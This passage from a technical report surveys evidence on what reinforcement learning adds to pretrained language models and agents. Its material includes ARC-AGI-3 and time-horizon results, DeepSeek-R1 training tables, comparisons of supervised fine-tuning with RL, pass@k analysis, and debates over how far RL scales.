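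The Provider Adapter harness is still a legitimate test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. A harness with built-in knowledge can be very misleading. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had written for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game with the same harness. The Standard score is the better guide for comparing models, but the higher Provider Adapter score is arguably more relevant to whether a language model can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because human players also remember their recent thoughts.

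Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra artificial general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

### How unfamiliar the games were

The scored games are private, but their format and 25 demonstration games are public. A developer could build thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became known and hasn't explained the gain.

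Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some reason for caution. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, considers this pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre. The results don't show what Anthropic trained on, and Astra may behave differently.

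Progress in other games has been less dramatic. OpenAI reports that Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the cutoff for the model's training data, though that data probably included a lot about the first game in the series. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on Earthborne Rangers, a card game that ends when the player runs out of cards. It found that the agents often pursued objectives recklessly and wasted cards that an expert would have saved.

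*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 language models on a range of games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, while Astra has 313. If these points work like chess ratings, Carbon should score about 65% against Astra. The scale is relative to a fixed group of models, so it doesn't measure how any of them would do against people.

### Longer tasks

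METR, which tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR's May update estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

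METR's tasks can only measure up to about sixteen hours, and METR calls higher values unreliable. The highest value listed on Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, 17 hours 25 minutes, is above that limit, so it is best read as approximate. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

A time horizon says nothing about how long an agent can work reliably. Suppose that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the task. A model with horizon $H$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

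$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

With a 16-hour horizon, an agent would complete an 8-hour task 71% of the time and a 5-hour task about 80% of the time. Real mistakes are less regular than this calculation assumes, and an agent can often repair them. An agent can extend its horizon by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. Demonstrations cover recovery badly, as the driving and Minecraft agents trained by imitation showed.

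### What developers disclose

GPT-4o and the models of 2026 differ in their training as well as their size. Sang and colleagues describe how developers moved agent skills into the network. OpenAI used large-scale RL to teach o1 to plan, and DeepSeek got similar behaviour from R1 by rewarding correct outcomes. OpenAI's o3 learned when to use tools as part of its reasoning, and OpenAI then fine-tuned a version of it to do research on the web.

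At least some agents still relied partly on supervised training. Moonshot generated a large set of synthetic tool-use records for its K2 model and combined them with several stages of RL. UI-TARS, an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, learned to predict clicks and key presses from recorded examples. Later agents of this kind added rewards for completing the task.

The companies say less about their newest models. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before they reply or use a tool, keeping earlier reasoning in view and summarizing the conversation when it gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness works the same way, so Astra got its higher score under conditions close to those of its training. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.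 Anthropic has been silent on Opus 5, so there are only guesses about its training. The Decoder, for example, suggests that the company paid people to label good moves and recoveries in similar puzzles and then used RL.

The results are strong evidence against the view that a system built on text prediction can't act in an environment it has never seen. In March 2026 a sceptic could have cited scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but six months later that argument no longer held. The general hypothesis from earlier in the report is the narrower claim that prediction itself leads to competence without a record of good behaviour. Astra's success does little to support that claim, because we would expect much the same result if pretraining supplied background knowledge and RL on thousands of tasks supplied the skill of acting.

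Comparing how a network plays before and after RL would help show the effect of reward, but the published ARC-AGI-3 scores are only for finished models. That effect is easier to see in smaller models whose training researchers control.

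## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, report a large language model's scores before and after RL in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned to predict text, and trained it with RL on problems whose answers a program can check. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They left out the usual supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would restrict what the model tried.

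### Rewarding only the right answer

The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked answers to mathematics problems against the known answers, and ran the model's code on test cases for programming problems. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for following the required layout. The quality of the reasoning had no effect on the reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the details of the training. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a response with reward $r_i$ got the advantage

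$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the right responses more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, including any sensible steps in a wrong response. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

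On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the most common of several answers to each problem was used, accuracy reached 86.7%, far above the average competitor's score.

The model's responses also grew longer. The model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often. The RL stage included no demonstrations of this, but the web contains many examples of people checking their work, so reward may have made a behavior the model had already learned in pretraining more common. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Part of the gain came from spending more computation on each problem. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens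 late in training, both accuracy and average response length jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built its main model, R1, by alternating supervised and RL stages.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Programming (Aider-Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 12.2% |
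| R1 Dev1 | Supervised, thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 6.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% | 25.6% |
| R1 Dev3 | Supervised, reasoning and other data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 44.8% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 53.3% |

RL on reasoning problems raised the model's AIME score by 15 points between Dev1 and Dev2 but hardly changed how well it followed instructions. The next supervised stage nearly doubled its Aider score, which Guo and colleagues attribute to added data on software engineering and other non-reasoning tasks. RL therefore improved the abilities it rewarded, and supervised data were a quick way to add others.

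### New rules for familiar tasks

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) directly compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some SFT, then continued training it with either more SFT or RL. Both continuations used one set of rules, and the test used another.

In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It used compass directions such as "northeast" in training and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had a version in words and a version with images.

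| Accuracy under the new rules | Starting model | After more supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are for single steps. If errors were independent, raising per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% would raise success on a ten-step route from 12% to 43%.

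In every case, more supervised training lowered performance and RL raised it, although the RL model still failed about 85% of the card problems. The fall to 1.3% is so large that the supervised model was probably still answering with compass directions when the prompt no longer allowed them.

The reward may not explain the whole difference. During RL, a checking program commented on each answer and the model could revise it. Chu and colleagues found that more rounds of checking improved generalisation. RL also depended on the earlier supervised stage, which had taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

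The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robot control. With OpenVLA, a model of the same kind as RT-2, RL fine-tuning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning when the meaning of the task or the execution of the movements changed. The two did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed.

One reply to Chu and colleagues is that the supervised model was trained on the wrong data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the gap in generalization between SFT and RL. It also notes that small models trained on the output of larger ones have sometimes matched or beaten RL-trained models at reasoning.

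Another reply blames the loss. The supervised update for a recorded token $y^*$ can be written as

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y^*)}{\pi_\theta(y^*)}$$

Dividing by the model's probability for each token gives unlikely tokens a very large weight. A token with a probability of 0.01 is weighted by a factor of 100, compared with 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5. A few surprising tokens can therefore dominate training and displace what the model already knew. *PriFT* (2026) cites several papers on modified losses, including one that calls its remedy "reward rectification". Multiplying each token's loss by its probability under the model cancels the division.

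Both replies attribute the poor generalisation to particular data or a particular loss, which weakens the slogan in the title. But filtered or reweighted demonstrations still contain only situations that the demonstrator reached, whereas RL trains the model on situations it reached itself.

### One attempt or 256

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$,

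$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right in 2% of samples almost always fails on a single attempt, but the probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%.

Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success counts as solving it, the base model scores 99.4% and the RL model 50%.

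Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL. On every mathematics test they tried, the RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version with 128 attempts. One RL model led by nearly 30% with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew. Results were similar on programming tests and questions about images, though the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

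A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the RL model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck therefore explains little of the base models' success.

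Distillation, meaning supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning, often widened the range of problems a model could solve. In these tests, it added new reasoning, while RL mostly made a model's existing reasoning more reliable. The new reasoning still has to come from a teacher, and DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on what a large model had learned through RL.

In many agentic tasks, dependability matters most. Someone who collects 256 answers needs a way to recognise the right one, and a robot that drops a cup can't undo the failed attempt.

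The finding is also specific to its time and methods. Most of the mathematics models had trained on two fairly standard collections of problems, and Yue and colleagues call for longer training and for RL on tasks with many turns. In 2025, Nvidia researchers working on ProRL trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. They reported that it solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum.

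### A question of coverage

A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so the claim that the base model could already do a task means little without a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number.

The dispute is therefore about coverage, meaning how often, before RL begins, the model produces the behaviour a task needs. The guarantee for return conditioning also depended on coverage, since high returns had to appear often enough in the recordings. R1-Zero went through its training questions about 1.6 times, with 16 responses each time, or roughly 26 per question. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 2%, the chance of getting at least one right answer to reinforce would be about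 40%. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 0.3%.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same limit for a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. If that probability is almost zero at the start, the model doesn't learn.

But coverage can grow during training, especially when a task needs a new combination of familiar skills. Suppose a task has four stages and the pretrained model succeeds at each 1% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 100 million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 1 in 400,000. If RL rewards each stage separately and raises each success rate to 50%, the model completes the whole task 6% of the time, which is in practice a new ability, even though the model could already do each stage occasionally.

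OpenAI's best Minecraft agent progressed from making crafting tables to making diamond pickaxes through RL that rewarded each item along the way. If only the pickaxe had earned a reward, there would probably have been no successful attempts to reinforce.

### Supervised training on successes

One way to make rare successes more common needs no policy gradient. The model makes many attempts, a program discards the failures, and supervised fine-tuning continues on the rest. R1's second supervised stage included data that DeepSeek had selected this way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective as

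$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = \sum_{\tau \in T^+} \mu(\tau)\, R(\tau) \log \pi(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $\mu(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy that collected the data produces it, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $T^+$ is the set of attempts with positive reward.

If no reward is negative, this quantity is closely tied to the expected reward $J(\pi)$ that RL maximises. Since $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$,

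$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau) R(\tau)\, \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)} \ \ge\ \sum_\tau \mu(\tau) R(\tau)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right) = J_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) + \text{constant}$$

Supervised training on successes therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025) draw this conclusion in *Supervised fine tuning on curated data is reinforcement learning (and can be improved)*.

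The two sides are equal when $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same, but the gap between them grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\mu$. If a successful attempt becomes ten times as likely as it was in the data, its true contribution to the reward grows tenfold, while its term in the lower bound grows only by a factor of 3.3. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that training without failed attempts keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, so further progress soon requires new attempts.

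*Agent Q* (2024), which trains web agents, reports that such filtering tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly for reasoning. Two earlier cases in this report also fall between supervised learning and RL. Filtered cloning used reward to pick episodes, and Recap used it to label the robot's actions. *Physical AI* uses a stricter convention, which counts fitting recorded actions as supervised learning even if the policy collected them itself. The name matters less than whether outcomes decide which actions the network learns, and whether it learns from its own attempts.

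Full RL still does better, which is surprising given so much overlap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why this happens in training on human preferences. In the usual procedure, one network learns from human comparisons to score responses, and RL then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The scores contain no information beyond what was in the comparisons, and the model's own responses add none, so training the language model directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

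Of the explanations that Swamy and colleagues considered, the best supported was that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In sudoku, for example, the rule for checking a completed grid fits in a sentence, and a learner could pick it up from a few marked examples. A method for solving sudokus is much more complicated, and many bad methods would agree with the same few examples. A learner that acquires the checking rule first can restrict its search to methods whose results pass the check. If this explanation is right, RL should have little advantage where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

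RL has a further advantage in mathematics with checkable answers, though this argument doesn't depend on it. The program that checks an answer is given the correct one in advance, so each check of a new attempt adds information.

### Small agents and their teachers

All of these language models were pretrained on an enormous amount of text. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights, which let the researchers control everything the agents learned. A large language model first acted as the expert in each environment. The small agents learned to predict its responses in successful episodes, then trained in the environment with PPO.

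The three environments were Crafter (the simplified Minecraft from the BALROG tests), WebShop (an online shop), and Alfworld-Dialogue, where a person's request leaves out something important, such as where an object should go, and the agent has to ask. For training on demonstrations alone, the table gives the best result among three sizes of agent. The agents that continued with RL had 5 or 10 million parameters and had seen only part of the demonstrations.

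| Environment | Expert | Demonstrations alone | Demonstrations, then RL | RL with continued expert supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements out of 22 | 12 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| WebShop, successful purchases | 70% | 58.0% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue, new tasks | 67.9% | 67.2% | 74.4% | Not given |

After RL, the agents beat their teachers in Alfworld-Dialogue and Crafter, but not in WebShop. The Alfworld-Dialogue result is the most reliable because it comes from 134 tasks the agent had not practised, whereas the RL figures for Crafter and WebShop come from episodes played during training. The agent's lead in Alfworld-Dialogue was about nine tasks, so chance may account for some of it. The WebShop teacher had itself learned the task through RL, which may be why the small agent couldn't beat it.

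Under continued supervision, training regularly returned to the expert's responses and penalised large changes in the agent's language. This helped a great deal in WebShop, but in Alfworld-Dialogue it lowered success on the validation tasks from 93.3% to 83.3%. It also kept the text readable. In a check on Crafter, the agent trained with plain PPO wrote the marker for an action more than once in 72% of its responses, compared with 3% for an agent with continued supervision and 0% before RL. The reward did not cover readability, so RL could make the text less readable, as it did when R1-Zero mixed languages.

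In a larger experiment, an agent with 12.6 million parameters played Crafter from images. It averaged 8.96 achievements after learning from demonstrations and 18.48 after 50 million decisions of RL with continued supervision. By the end of a run of nearly 100 million decisions, it was collecting diamonds in 29% of episodes. Extending training to a billion decisions raised its average only to 19.19.

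Sorokin and colleagues compare this with published Crafter scores of 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.00 for Claude Opus 5. The comparison is loose because those models played from text under a different protocol and had no such practice. Still, it suggests that RL can make a tiny network very skilled at one game.

These agents are useful evidence on coverage. Each reached a workable starting point from 21,000 to 33,000 recorded decisions and no web text. But large pretrained models had produced those decisions, so the agents got much of the benefit of pretraining indirectly.

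### From games to other problems

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 simple games at once. The games show their boards as grids of text characters, and the model names an action each turn. After 100 training updates, its average return on new levels of the same games had risen from 0.012 to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1.

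They then gave the model 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry, graphs and puzzles. These problems require a direct answer rather than a sequence of moves. For comparison, they also trained the same model with RL on 100 mathematics problems and on 100 programming problems.

| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None after the original model | 56.04% |
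| RL on programming | 58.98% |
| RL on mathematics | 62.29% |
| RL on games | 63.48% |

Training on games improved reasoning on problems that were not games. It beat training on mathematics by only 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs, so the order of the top two could easily change with another run. Since RL on mathematics gave most of the same improvement, much of it may come from a general effect, such as better use of long reasoning, and less from anything particular to games.

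The evidence for transfer was inconclusive on MathArena, a set of math competition problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. The starting model was also extensively pretrained, so the experiment can't show whether a network trained only on games would have improved at algebra.

### How much credit reward deserves

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who doubts that a network can imitate years of learning, thinks most of a modern language model's ability still comes from imitation. He speaks of "sprinkling" reinforcement learning over pretraining. In a 2026 interview, Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, summed up this view of the models as a thin layer of goal-seeking on top of an imitator.

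Byrnes's main argument concerns the amount of information. In pretraining, every token comes with the right answer. In RL, the model may write for several minutes and then learn only whether the result was good or bad. The same amount of computation should therefore change the weights much less. Byrnes also cites research in which base models usually found an RL model's answer within a thousand attempts. That makes the contribution of RL about

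$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

A random network would have an astronomically small chance of producing the same answer, so pretraining must supply hundreds or thousands of bits. Byrnes adds that people outside the AI companies, including himself, may not know about the best current methods.

The estimate of ten bits applies to single answers. In the four-stage example above, RL raised the success rate from 1 in 100 million to 6%, a gain of 22.6 bits, and longer tasks allow larger gains. A few bits can also decide whether an agent is useful. For example, choosing correctly at each of ten forks in a road takes only ten bits.

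The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL on language models scales poorly. He estimates that an improvement as large as that from one GPT generation to the next would need about a million times as much RL computation (cited in Dwarkesh Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, 2025).

The estimate starts from charts for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. On mathematics tests, letting the model reason for 100 times as long typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%. To get the same improvement from more RL took roughly 10,000 times as much training, or twice as many factors of ten. A new GPT generation meant about 100 times as much pretraining, which is worth about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Doubling the factors of ten again gives

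$$\left(10^{3}\right)^2 = 10^{6}$$

On this view, the early gains from RL were cheap because companies had spent so little on it. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training several-fold. RL's main benefit would then be letting models make good use of long reasoning, which adds to the cost of every run.

This is a rough calculation from a few charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis. Patel points out that RL has no well-fitted public trend like the one for pretraining, so there is no firm basis for confident forecasts in either direction. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in 2026, so there doesn't seem to have been a general slowdown since late 2025. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of that improvement came from RL.

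Patel is concerned by how narrowly RL works. Companies pay suppliers to build training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need these environments, because it could pick up such skills on the job. The strongest counterargument is that training a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company or even one day.

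Others put more weight on how much RL can improve a skill once a training environment exists. They cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign that RL can produce superhuman ability in narrow areas, even with models no larger than DeepSeek-V3. Those results aren't superhuman, since students win gold medals every year. AlphaZero is a better example, though chess is unusually well suited to RL.

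People who hold this view generally agree with Patel that building environments by hand is the bottleneck. One proposal is to apply RL to ordinary text instead. The model would reason before predicting each next word, and a better prediction would earn a higher reward. Every document would become a training environment, as it already is for pretraining. This method would use far more computation per word than pretraining, and critics expect that using the same computation to train a larger model would improve predictions more.
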